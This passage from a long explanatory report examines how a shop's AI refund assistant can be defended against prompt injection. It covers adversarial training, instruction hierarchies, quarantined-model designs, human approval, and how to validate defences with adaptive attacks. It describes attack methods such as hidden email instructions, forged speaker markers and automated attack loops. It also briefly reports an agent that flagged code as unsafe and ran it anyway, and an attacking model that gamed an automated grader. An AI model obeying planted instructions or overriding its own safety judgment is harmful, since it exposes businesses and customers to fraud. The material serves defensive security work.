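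| Testing the whole assistant before launch and after changes | Shop | Testing firm | Software firm confirms that the tested setup matches the live one | Dated report on the setup and attacks tested | Notice of a change from the software firm |
| Accepting the remaining loss | Shop | Shop's owner | Shop's accountant | Signed loss estimate | More than €400 lost in a month |

The €50 rule takes up two rows because its two parts can fail separately. The code may fail to hold a suspicious refund, or an employee with 60 refunds waiting may approve them all without reading them. Counting each customer's monthly total stops an attacker from avoiding the rule by asking for ten refunds of €49.

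The shop is accountable for testing the whole assistant, as ETSI requires of System Operators. If the shop hires the testing firm itself, the software firm no longer decides what the test of its own product covers. A small shop may not be able to afford a test after every update, but several of the software firm's customers could share one test of the common product and pay separately only for checks of their own limits.

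The €400 threshold comes from the earlier loss estimate, which assumed ten malicious emails a month with a 5% success rate. If each successful attack loses €200, it takes at least three to lose more than €400. That should happen in only about 1% of months if the estimate is right, so a loss that large is a good reason to suspect the estimate is wrong.

The evidence should reflect how much the assistant does without human approval. CoSAI asks for quarterly tests of the human override when people approve or supervise an agent's actions. When an agent acts alone within its field, CoSAI asks for tests of the shutdown mechanism every month or after each deployment. If the shop stopped holding refunds for approval, it would have to test more often to replace the staff's judgement.

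A table like this creates no penalties. CoSAI leaves consequences to law, contracts and company policy, so the shop's contracts should refer to the table and state what happens if a party fails to do its part.

### A control with two owners and a control with none

Suppose an early draft of the table had made the shop and the software firm jointly accountable for the refund limit, with the software firm's cap at €500 and the shop's at €200. In December the shop raises its cap to €5,000 for Christmas returns, believing that the software firm's cap still applies. The same week, the software firm removes its cap because another customer has complained and because it knows that the shop has one. Either change alone would have been fairly harmless, but together they raise the expected loss from €100 to €2,500 a month, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

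Both companies can keep a cap, and a second one is useful if the first fails, but one company has to be responsible for the highest amount that can leave the account. In the completed table that company is the shop, and the software firm should have to tell the shop before changing its own cap. When two parties have separate duties, as the model company and the software firm do for prompt injection, the table should split the control into two rows.

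Controls that have to be repeated are more likely to lack an owner. Suppose the draft assigned every test before launch but none afterwards. Six months later the model company releases a new version of its model, tests it and notifies the software firm. The software firm switches to the new version, which writes better replies. The testing firm's contract ended at launch, and the shop does not know that anything has changed. Nobody tests the new version with hostile emails before a fraudster sends one. ETSI's recommendation to retest after major updates would not necessarily help, because the model company and the software firm are both Developers and the model company did retest its own part.

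An empty cell is easy to notice, but a control that nobody thought of is harder to notice because it has no row. To find missing controls, the parties can take each attack they have traced and check whether the table lists a control that should stop it.

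## Defences inside the model and defences around it

In the shop's table, the model company is responsible for only one control, training the model to resist planted instructions. The software firm and the shop are responsible for the rest. This split reflects what each company can change.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the model practises against attacks. Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the standard formulation in 2018, as one problem inside another:

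min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer and θ stands for the model's weights. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and *S* is the set of changes the developer wants to defend against. The inner part searches *S* for the change that causes the largest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the average (E) of those losses as small as possible.

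The formula explains why the method needs more computation and why it reduces accuracy. The inner search has to run again for every batch of training data. If it takes ten steps, and each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary update, training takes about 11 times as much. Raff and colleagues' estimate is higher, at 100 to 1,000 times. Accuracy falls because the weights that do best against the worst changes are usually not the ones that do best on ordinary inputs. The method also protects only against the changes in *S*, so training a face-recognition model against tiny changes to pixels may not protect it against a man wearing a wig.

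The inner search is much harder for a language model that uses tools. Words cannot change by a tiny amount as pixels can, and nobody can calculate backwards through a tool call to find the most damaging text, so the developer has to search by trial and error. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two search methods, each of which rewrites a planted text up to about 250 times per task, using the result of each failed attempt. Running both on all 420 test cases could have taken 209,160 runs of the agent for each version of the model. Developers therefore often train one attacking model, run it on many practice tasks, keep every planted text that works and retrain the target on the collection. This collection replaces the true maximum in the formula, so the defence depends on which texts the collection contains.

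### When more attacks give a weaker defence

He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of working attack texts gives a better defence. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. On Llama-8B, their success rates were closer, at 27% and 25%.

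They then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to copy what it did when there was no attack. In reward training, it attempts the user's task and earns a reward only if it finishes without obeying the planted text. Finally, they tried three attacks not used in the training. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for a collection made with PIPETTE, their own system.

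| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But two of those three differences were only one task and two tasks, and the exception was also a difference of one task, so the finding rests mostly on the top row. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results do not show how often attacks succeed on typical tasks.

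The likely explanation is that an attacking model rewarded for every success tends to reuse whatever works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools also encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one trick and remain open to others. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause, and they have not checked their measure of variety against human judgement.

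PIPETTE tries to collect a variety of attacks. A language model describes how each successful text misled the agent, and the system condenses these descriptions into 32 basic techniques. The attacking model then gets extra reward for a successful attack that the known techniques do not explain well. In the second half, the agent learns to check before each action whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on individual words instead of a single mark for the whole task.

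That feedback is meant to protect usefulness. Imitation training produced the lowest counts in the table, but it also did the most harm to ordinary work. On the two older collections, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to about 16%. A model can learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. With the full PIPETTE system, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before. That difference is too small to show an improvement, but there was no sign of a loss.

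The full system was tested on four models against five kinds of attack that use text written in advance. It held the average success rate below 0.5% on three of the models. On the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from 47% to 2.2%. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times did better. They hijacked up to 4 of the 40 hard cases (10%) on GPT-OSS-20B, down from 37 before the training, and two at most on the other two models tested this way. These attackers used a small model to write their texts, and He and colleagues expect that attackers with a bigger budget might succeed more often. The defended models were also fairly small, with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

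If the model company reports that it trained against a million successful attacks, the software firm should not give that number too much weight. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking how many distinct techniques the attacks covered and how often the hardened agent still finished its job.

### Provenance checks on training data

Adversarial training helps little against a backdoor, because the developer would have to guess the trigger to train the model against it. The developer has a better opportunity to defend against backdoors earlier, when choosing the training data.

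A provenance check records each document's address, publisher and date of collection along with its hash. This lets the developer limit how much text any one unknown publisher contributes. If a supplier turns out after training to have been malicious, the developer can also look up which versions of the model were trained on its documents. Nobody can reconstruct the record reliably later, because web pages change and disappear.

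A record of where a page came from does not show that its content can be trusted. Souly and colleagues' result also makes a per-publisher limit less reassuring, because a patient attacker could spread a small number of poisoned documents across many sites.

For the software firm's own monthly training, the record would state which customer sent each email and which member of staff approved the refund.

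### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers also train language models to give instructions different weight depending on their source. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the model follows the application's standing instructions first, and follows user requests and tool outputs only when they do not conflict with those instructions. Eric Wallace and colleagues published the first such training method in 2024. They created examples in which instructions at three levels contradict each other, and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-level instruction.

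The ranking only works if the surrounding software labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement, because a model trained this way gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label. If the software firm's code puts the customer's email where the user's own request belongs, the model will give the email a user's authority. Attackers can also forge the markers that separate one speaker from another. In He and colleagues' tests, this was the most successful ordinary attack on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, with a 46% success rate.

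The software firm also has to write standing instructions that a hostile email would contradict. If they say only "refund customers whose goods arrive damaged", a false claim that every order arrived damaged does not contradict them. A model that ignored all instructions in emails would be safer but nearly useless to the shop, because honest customers give instructions too, such as "please send the replacement to my office". Models trained this way are known to refuse too much. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the training with five levels that settles conflicts more accurately than standard training, with far fewer needless refusals.

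Recent results show progress, but models remain quite vulnerable. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that extra training of this kind made a version of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini more resistant to prompt injection without any change to its standing instructions. However, ordinary attacks hijacked GPT-OSS-20B 47% of the time, even though it had already had such training. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that needs only about ten attempts per case. On a public set of agent tasks, it succeeded against Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro in 86.7% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 53.3% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40%. All three figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so the test may have included few cases. The three models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

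### The inseparability argument

Could enough training turn this ranking into a guarantee? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not. Their proof, in a preprint, makes three assumptions about the model:

- It converts trusted instructions and outside text into numbers in the same way and processes them together.
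- Nothing unforgeable marks which text is which.
- The decisions that matter, such as whether to call a refund tool, come out of that same shared computation.

The word "refund" starts with the same numbers in the shop's standing instructions as in a fraudster's email. Later stages of the model combine each word with its context, which gives clues about where it came from, but Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible detector then guesses the source wrongly with probability

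½ × (1 − *T*)

where *T* measures how far the two kinds of text differ inside the model. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If *T* were 0.9, the detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

The argument continues that the model must read the email to answer it, so the email's content reaches the part of the computation that determines how the model uses tools. Developers can try to train the model to handle that content safely. But training covers a limited number of texts, and an attacker can express the same request in endless ways, using other languages, odd characters or meaningless additions, so training cannot guarantee that the model will handle every version safely.

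This reasoning supports the conclusion that training alone gives no guarantee, which David C had reached less formally. It does not support the last step of the main proof, which goes from the defence being unable to guarantee the right decision on some untested text to the model getting that text wrong. A model could in principle be right about every text without anybody being able to prove it.

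The property at the centre of the proof is that the model makes the same decision about texts with the same meaning. This is also not quite resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker spelled it, would have this property and still empty the shop's account.

The argument also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. When Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on two small models, both models refused every time, though the wording and length of their replies changed. The researchers themselves say that imperfect defences are still worthwhile.

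The proof does not cover systems that break one of its assumptions. A developer could process instructions and outside text separately, or attach to each word a mark that outsiders cannot forge. An experimental design called ASIDE is a step towards this, representing the same word differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Only a model developer can build such a system, and it would not necessarily be secure just because the proof does not apply to it. The other way to break an assumption is to have something outside the model authorise the tool calls, which the software firm can do today.

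### Narrow tools and checks on each action

The software firm could give the assistant the payment system's whole interface, including the power to issue vouchers and change bank details. Or it could write a narrow tool that takes an order number and refunds that order once, to the card used to pay for it. An attacker who fools the model can misuse either tool, but can do much less with the narrow one. Limiting access in this way is called least privilege. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for every agent, along with running the agent's actions in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with only the access that the task needs.

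Filtering a powerful tool is a poor alternative. The bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested could run only approved terminal commands, and its developers had banned an option that let one search command start other programs. But they had overlooked a similar option that required confirmation, which an attacker could supply automatically. The testers took control of the server, which gave them access to copies of other subscribers' code.

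An agent's permissions must also depend on whose request it is handling. The assistant may need to refund any of the shop's customers, but while it handles one customer's email it needs access only to that customer's orders. The software firm's code can enforce this limit using the sender's verified account, without relying on the model.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and Amazon's cloud business AWS, which sells security products. They recommend that a separate program check every tool call and block any that no rule allows. This program still works when an attacker has completely fooled the model. They also warn against letting one component hold sensitive data, communicate with outsiders and read untrusted text at once. The shop's assistant does all three,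 which is a reason to split it up.

### A design pattern for the refund assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways of building an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger harmful actions. One of them, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two language models. The privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. For the shop, the software firm could build it like this:

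1. An email arrives. The privileged model learns only that there is a new message and which customer account sent it.
2. It asks the quarantined model to fill in a form with the type of request, one order number and one reason from a fixed list.
3. An ordinary program checks the form. The order number has to consist of digits and the reason has to be on the list. If the form fails the check, a member of staff gets the email.
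4. The privileged model reads the completed form and requests a refund for that order.
5. The refund tool's code confirms that the order belongs to the sender and that nobody has refunded it already, then applies the €50 rule.
6. The quarantined model drafts a reply. The software sends the draft to the customer without showing it to the privileged model.

Suppose the white-text email now tells the assistant to refund every order on the account. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it has no refund tool, and the form has room for only one order. The worst it can do is enter the wrong order or a false reason. The fraudster could have made the same false claim openly, and a shop with human staff faces that risk too. If the fraudster sent a separate email for each order, the limit on the customer's monthly total would cap the refunds.

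The pattern does not make the quarantined model harder to fool. If the firm gave the model other customers' records to help it write replies, a planted instruction could make it copy those records into the draft. The firm should therefore show it only the email and the order in question.

However, the assistant can no longer handle requests that do not fit the form. For example, a customer might write that two of six glasses broke and ask for replacements, rather than a refund, to be sent to her sister's address. A single model with all the tools might handle this well, but the new design passes it to the staff. If 300 emails a month fail the check and each takes five minutes, the staff spend 25 hours a month on them. The firm can add fields for common requests, but every field that accepts free text gives an attacker a way to reach the privileged model.

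A stricter pattern would let the model choose only from a fixed list of harmless actions, such as sending a link to the returns page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this much safer, but the shop's assistant could then no longer issue refunds.

They discuss these trade-offs but don't measure them. He and colleagues measured a related design called CaMeL, in which the privileged model writes a small program for the task before any untrusted text comes in. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 33% to 1.7%. The share of tasks completed fell from 62% to 58% without an attack, and from 44% to 37% during one. On Llama-8B, task completion fell only during attacks. These were general office tasks, and an assistant that mostly handles refunds may lose less.

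Filters can do more harm than that. The detector PromptGuard stopped nearly all attacks that used forged speaker markers, but it did so by discarding the whole document. The agent it protected completed only 16% of its users' tasks under that attack, half as many as with no defence. The shop would lose a real complaint if, for example, the customer had pasted in text from a malicious website that contained a hidden instruction.

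### Human approval and logs

Someone at the shop can approve each large refund, but their judgment depends on what they see. In Eykholt and colleagues' test, a developer had to tag a bug report before the assistant would work on it, and the assistant's makers treated the tag as consent to everything that followed. The assistant read instructions that the testers had hidden in an empty link, which did not appear on the developer's screen. The approval screen at the shop should therefore show the order, the amount and the customer's refund history from the shop's own records, and flag any hidden text in the email.

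Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Human approval works better when another control has already reduced the number of actions people must review.

Logs can show what happened in an attack and sometimes help end it sooner, but they do not prevent it. Eykholt and colleagues found that the agents' internal steps were not always recorded. Existing monitoring missed the attack on the bug-fixing assistant because the commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The shop's payment system would have the same problem, since fraudulent and legitimate refunds come from the same software. To tell them apart, the software firm has to record the email, the completed form and the tool call together, and keep the record where the assistant cannot change it.

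### Builders who leave security to others

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers of agents often leave security either to the language model, through vague instructions, or to users who cannot fully assess the risks. The makers of the bug-fixing assistant relied on users' consent. The second product the researchers tested, a platform on which customers could build their own agents, imposed few restrictions because its makers assumed that customers would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. When the researchers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside computer, the platform's model flagged the code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

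This evidence comes from two products that IBM's researchers tested in 2025, so it cannot show how common the habit is. But it fits what practitioners told Mink and colleagues about security being somebody else's job, and it makes ETSI's joint duties look riskier.

Eykholt and colleagues propose that researchers supply ready-made secure components, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple command. A sandbox would have contained much of the damage in both tests. The idea is sensible where many products need the same protection, because specialists could maintain one expensive component for all of them.

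It would do less for the shop, because a fraudulent refund uses the payment tool exactly as the software firm intended, and a ready-made sandbox has no basis for blocking a €5,000 refund for a broken lamp. Components that leave the settings to the user can also go wrong. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in February 2026 and found layers of permission lists whose rules of precedence were so complicated that users could easily misconfigure them. A ready-made component for refunds would need a low default limit that the shop could deliberately raise.

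### Which defences can replace one another

Defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text overlap a great deal. *IH-Challenge* found that most of the added system mitigations that helped GPT-5-Mini had less effect on the better-trained version, and some made it less resistant. A software firm that buys a stronger model may therefore be able to drop a filter or a paragraph of warnings, but only after testing the model and these defences together.

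Limits on actions can make up for a lot of missing resistance in the model, because they cap the loss however the attacker got through. Resistance can't replace the limits in the same way, because it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. In the earlier estimate, a 5% success rate and a €200 limit gave an expected loss of €100 a month. Suppose a new model cuts the success rate to 0.5%, and the shop is reassured and raises the limit to €20,000. The expected loss rises to €1,000 a month, because the limit has gone up a hundredfold while the success rate has fallen only tenfold.

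A refund limit does not help if a planted instruction makes the shop's assistant insult a customer or misstate the returns policy, because the harm is in the reply itself. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the reply would help, as would using a model that is more resistant to planted instructions. The shop needs one of these defences even if its payment system is perfectly safe.

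Provenance checks have the fewest substitutes. If the model company neglects its training data, its customers can only reduce the damage.

Isolation and human approval each cover part of what the other misses. The form handles more routine emails than any employee could read carefully, and employees deal with the requests it rejects. A shop that relied on approval alone would need enough staff to check every refund properly, so having an assistant would save it little.

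## Validating a defence

Suppose the software firm has built the form, the narrow refund tool and the €50 rule, and its own tests suggest that they work. The testing firm must now find out whether they still work against someone trying to beat them. It should decide what it is testing for before it sends the first hostile email, because once there are results, every party will have a stake in how they are interpreted.

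### The threat model and the pass mark

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. The shop's might describe a customer with a verified account and a few genuine orders who wants refunds the shop does not owe. This customer can send any number of emails but cannot log in to the payment system, and knows how the assistant works because anyone can subscribe to it. Without a threat model, the software firm could dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and the testing firm could spend its two weeks on attacks nobody would try.

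The shop also needs a pass mark. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) describes a European technology lab whose developers ran repeated tests and extensive benchmarks on a chatbot, but still faced the question of when its performance was "good enough". They were testing general reliability rather than resistance to attack. A company testing a defence against attacks is more tempted to set the pass mark late, because it has already paid for the defence and will want to call the measured rate acceptable.

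The earlier loss estimate assumed a 5% success rate and a €200 limit, so the shop could set three conditions:

- The testers are 95% confident that fewer than 5% of hostile emails obtain a refund the shop does not owe.
- No email obtains more than €200.
- The assistant still handles at least 90 out of 100 ordinary emails correctly.

The last condition stops an assistant from passing by refusing everything.

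The parties must also agree on what counts as a successful attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of 12 defences for language models, used two definitions. Human attackers in a competition scored only if the agent obeyed the planted instruction and also finished its user's task, while automated attacks only had to make the agent obey the instruction. The competition's definition is harder to meet, but the user is less likely to notice an attack that meets it. If an email fools the shop's model but an employee refuses the resulting refund, the attack should not count as a loss. The testers should still record it, because a busier employee may approve the refund.

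### Access and the developer's claim

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker may know everything about the model, including its weights, may see only its outputs and the scores it gives to possible answers, or may see the outputs alone. What the attacker knows about the defence also matters. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and blocks any tool call that appears in both runs. On one model, an automated attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

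The testing firm should therefore ask for the standing instructions, the list of components, the rules in the refund tool and the logs of each attempt, none of which a customer would see. Fraudsters can practise for months on their own subscription, while the testing firm has two weeks, and inside knowledge makes up for some of the missing time. The testing firm can give this reason if the software firm objects that real fraudsters have none of this information. The model company will probably refuse to share its weights, in which case the testers can continue without them and record the refusal.

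Next, the testers should repeat the developer's own test on the same version with the same settings. If the software firm claims an attack success rate of 1% and the testers measure 8% with the same emails, the two setups differ somewhere, and the testers need to find the difference before they try harder attacks. Otherwise they might break the defence only because they installed it wrongly. Nasr and colleagues followed each original evaluation where they could, and saw attack success rates as low as 1% for two of the defences before they began their own attacks.

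The testers also have to check the program that counts successes. Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders can be fooled in the same way as the models they grade. In one test, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, but it showed little about the defence. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand. Checking is easier for the shop's testers, who can see whether the money has left a test payment account.

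### Why a fixed list of known attacks misleads

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a published list of attacks against it. Researchers working on image classifiers learned long ago not to trust the result. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry got past the 13 published defences mentioned earlier. Many of those defences had already withstood adaptive attacks (designed with knowledge of the particular defence) by the people who proposed them.

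In the 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues, including Tramèr and Carlini, argue that researchers on language models had forgotten the lesson, and that most tested their defences on old attack texts or with generic attack programs on a small budget. The old texts are known because they worked against earlier models, so the developers of a new defence may have trained it on those texts or similar ones. If they did, a good score shows mainly that the defence works on attacks like those in its training data.

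The 12 defences cover four approaches. Three change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text ("prompt sandwiching") or by marking which text to trust ("spotlighting"). Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are separate filters that look for hostile text, and two, including MELON, rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of the model.

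The automated attacks all repeatedly propose texts, score how close each comes to success, and revise the best ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in three ways. The first calculates changes from the model's internals, the second trains an attacking model by reward, and the third has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. They used the third for most of the prompt injection tests, with up to 800 attempts per case on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public set of office tasks for agents. The table gives their results for two commercial models. The "fixed" column shows results for a standard attack text that comes with AgentDojo.

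| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
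| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

GPT-5 Mini has no column for the fixed attack because that attack never succeeded against it, even without a defence. A validator who relied on the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score for a setup that the adaptive attack broke in three quarters of cases.

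The defences that rely on training did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, the attacking model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded every time.

The last condition in the shop's pass mark would have caught another problem. PIGuard held up best on Gemini-2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

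Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competitors beat every challenge. Both people and the automated attack tried 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A testing firm that assigns two people to the shop's assistant should expect to miss attacks that a crowd would find.

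These results can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to another. The attackers also had a favourable position. Against the filters, for example, the program could see how suspicious each attempt was rated. The researchers left out CaMeL and other designs that plan before reading untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases. That is a fair reason, and they suggest testing such designs on tasks where the plan has to depend on the text. But five of the researchers helped design CaMeL, so it would be better for somebody else to run that test.

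Some work from 2026 has met part of the challenge. Models trained with PIPETTE resisted most attacks that adapted to them, but the attackers used a small language model and about 250 attempts, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini-2.5 Pro and allowed 800. Because PIPETTE's test was easier, it may not do as well under the conditions Nasr and colleagues used.

A fixed list of attacks is still useful for quick checks. If an old attack starts working again after an update, the software firm finds out within minutes. But a defence that stops every attack on the list may still be unsound. When testers do find successful attacks, they should count the distinct techniques as well as the total, because He and colleagues found that a larger collection of successful attacks can make for a weaker defence.

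### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose the testing firm sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and none obtains a refund. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, let *p* be the chance that any one email succeeds. If the emails are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

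If the attack's true success rate were above 1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 emails. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 emails without a success.

A rate of 1% is less comforting than it sounds when an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

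1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the shop received ten malicious emails a month, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one successful attack in any month and about a 70% chance in a year. It could afford those losses at €200 each, but if one success could expose every customer's address, the shop would need a control that did not depend on the model.

The calculation assumes the 300 emails are independent, but they may not be. If the testers wrote ten emails and made 30 slight variations of each, all the versions of one email might succeed or fail together. The test would then contain only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

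The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. A tester who has seen three hundred attacks fail still knows little about emails in Polish if the attacks were all in English, or about a text that somebody wrote after studying the assistant if they all came from an old list. No number of trials can fix this, which is why Nasr and colleagues say that even the best result for a defence means only that the evaluation failed to show it was broken.

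Their figures also show how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the rate per determined attacker. In the competition, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded against a small version of GPT-5 that used prompt sandwiching, depending on how long the model reasoned. At 0.3%, 500 independent submissions would still have about a 78% chance of at least one success. The shop needs the rate per email to estimate its losses. To judge what a patient attacker could do, it needs to know how often an attacker eventually gets through, and after how many attempts. A tester who reports "the attack success rate" without saying which rate they mean could mislead the shop by a factor of a hundred or more.

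Part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive columns comes from the number of attempts, because the adaptive attack could keep trying. When it broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini, it needed a median of 58 attempts, which matches a constant chance of about 1.2% per attempt. If every case had that chance, almost none would have survived 800 attempts, but a quarter did. Some cases must have been much harder than others, so a single average rate would describe any of them poorly. The testing firm should report separate results for each kind of request, such as refunds, vouchers and changes of address.

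The shop can use the same arithmetic to choose the size of the test. To show a rate below 5%, 59 emails are enough if none succeeds. That test is cheap, but an assistant with a true rate of 2%, well within the pass mark, would pass it only 30% of the time. With 300 emails, the assistant can pass even if up to eight succeed, and one with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. The software firm should be willing to help pay for the larger test, since that test is less likely to fail a good product.

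### Testing the whole assistant

The testers should attack the assistant as the shop will run it, with the real limits and approval screen and a payment account that holds test money, because the system can still pay out twice for one order even if the model resists 99% of planted instructions.

The form in the software firm's design needs this kind of test. Suppose the testers fool the quarantined model (the one that reads the email) in 40 of 300 attempts, and the worst result is a wrong reason on the form. They then need to check whether that reason can make the ordinary code issue a refund without a return, and whether two emails sent at the same second both pass the check for an earlier refund. These would be conventional software faults, and finding them takes a different skill from writing hostile prompts.

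Switching the defences off one at a time also helps to show what each one adds. If no fraudulent refund gets through whether the filter is on or off, the filter has added no protection in this test, although it may still be turning away honest customers. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still succeeded against several filters used together, so the testing firm should not assume that two defences are twice as good as one.

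The test should also include the employees who approve refunds. The testers can mix planted requests with ordinary ones over several days and count how many of the planted ones the staff approve. The shop's owner has to agree in advance, and the aim should be to improve the approval screen or the workload rather than to catch anyone out.

### Reporting limits and voiding the result

A useful report lets another tester repeat the work. It should contain the dates, the version of each component, the settings, the access the testers had, the number of attempts of each kind and every successful attack. It should also list what the testers did not try. If they had no time to test attachments, the shop needs to know before it lets customers attach files. The details of working attacks can go in a separate document for the companies that must fix the flaws.

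The report also needs a list of changes that would void its results. The shop's responsibility table already lists most of them, but the testers have to match each change to the results it affects. For example, a new version of the language model voids the success rate but not the test of the payment limit, because that limit does not depend on the model. If the shop lowers its limit from €200 to €100, only a quick check that the new setting works is needed.

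If the software firm retrained an assistant every month, each test result would apply for only a month. When ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008, a specification for automated, ongoing assessment, it argued that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. The shop could run the fixed list of attacks automatically after each monthly update and pay for a new adaptive test after a larger change, or once a year if none occurs. Automation makes frequent checks affordable, but they will have the weaknesses of any fixed list unless someone keeps adding new attacks.

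### Who should validate

| Validator | Access | Who usually pays | Who usually decides what to publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, logs and the developers themselves | The company that built or runs the system | The company | Its managers may want the launch to go ahead |
| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract grants | The builder or the buyer | The client | It wants to be hired again |
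| Accredited body (one that a national authority has approved to assess against a standard) | Whatever the assessment scheme requires | The company under assessment | The scheme's rules, often limited to a certificate | It may know the standard better than the attacks |
| Public institute | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | Taxpayers | The institute, within the terms of its access | It has few staff for ordinary products |

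The people most skilled at testing a defence are often not independent of it. Nasr and colleagues advise people who propose a defence to spend time trying to break it themselves, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. Sander Schulhoff, one of the study's main contributors, had published a description of prompt sandwiching a year before he and his co-authors broke it. Many of those co-authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the team reported a 90% attack success rate against Model Armor, a Google product. Insiders can be good and honest testers, but a buyer can't easily tell which ones are honest, which is the main reason to want an outsider.

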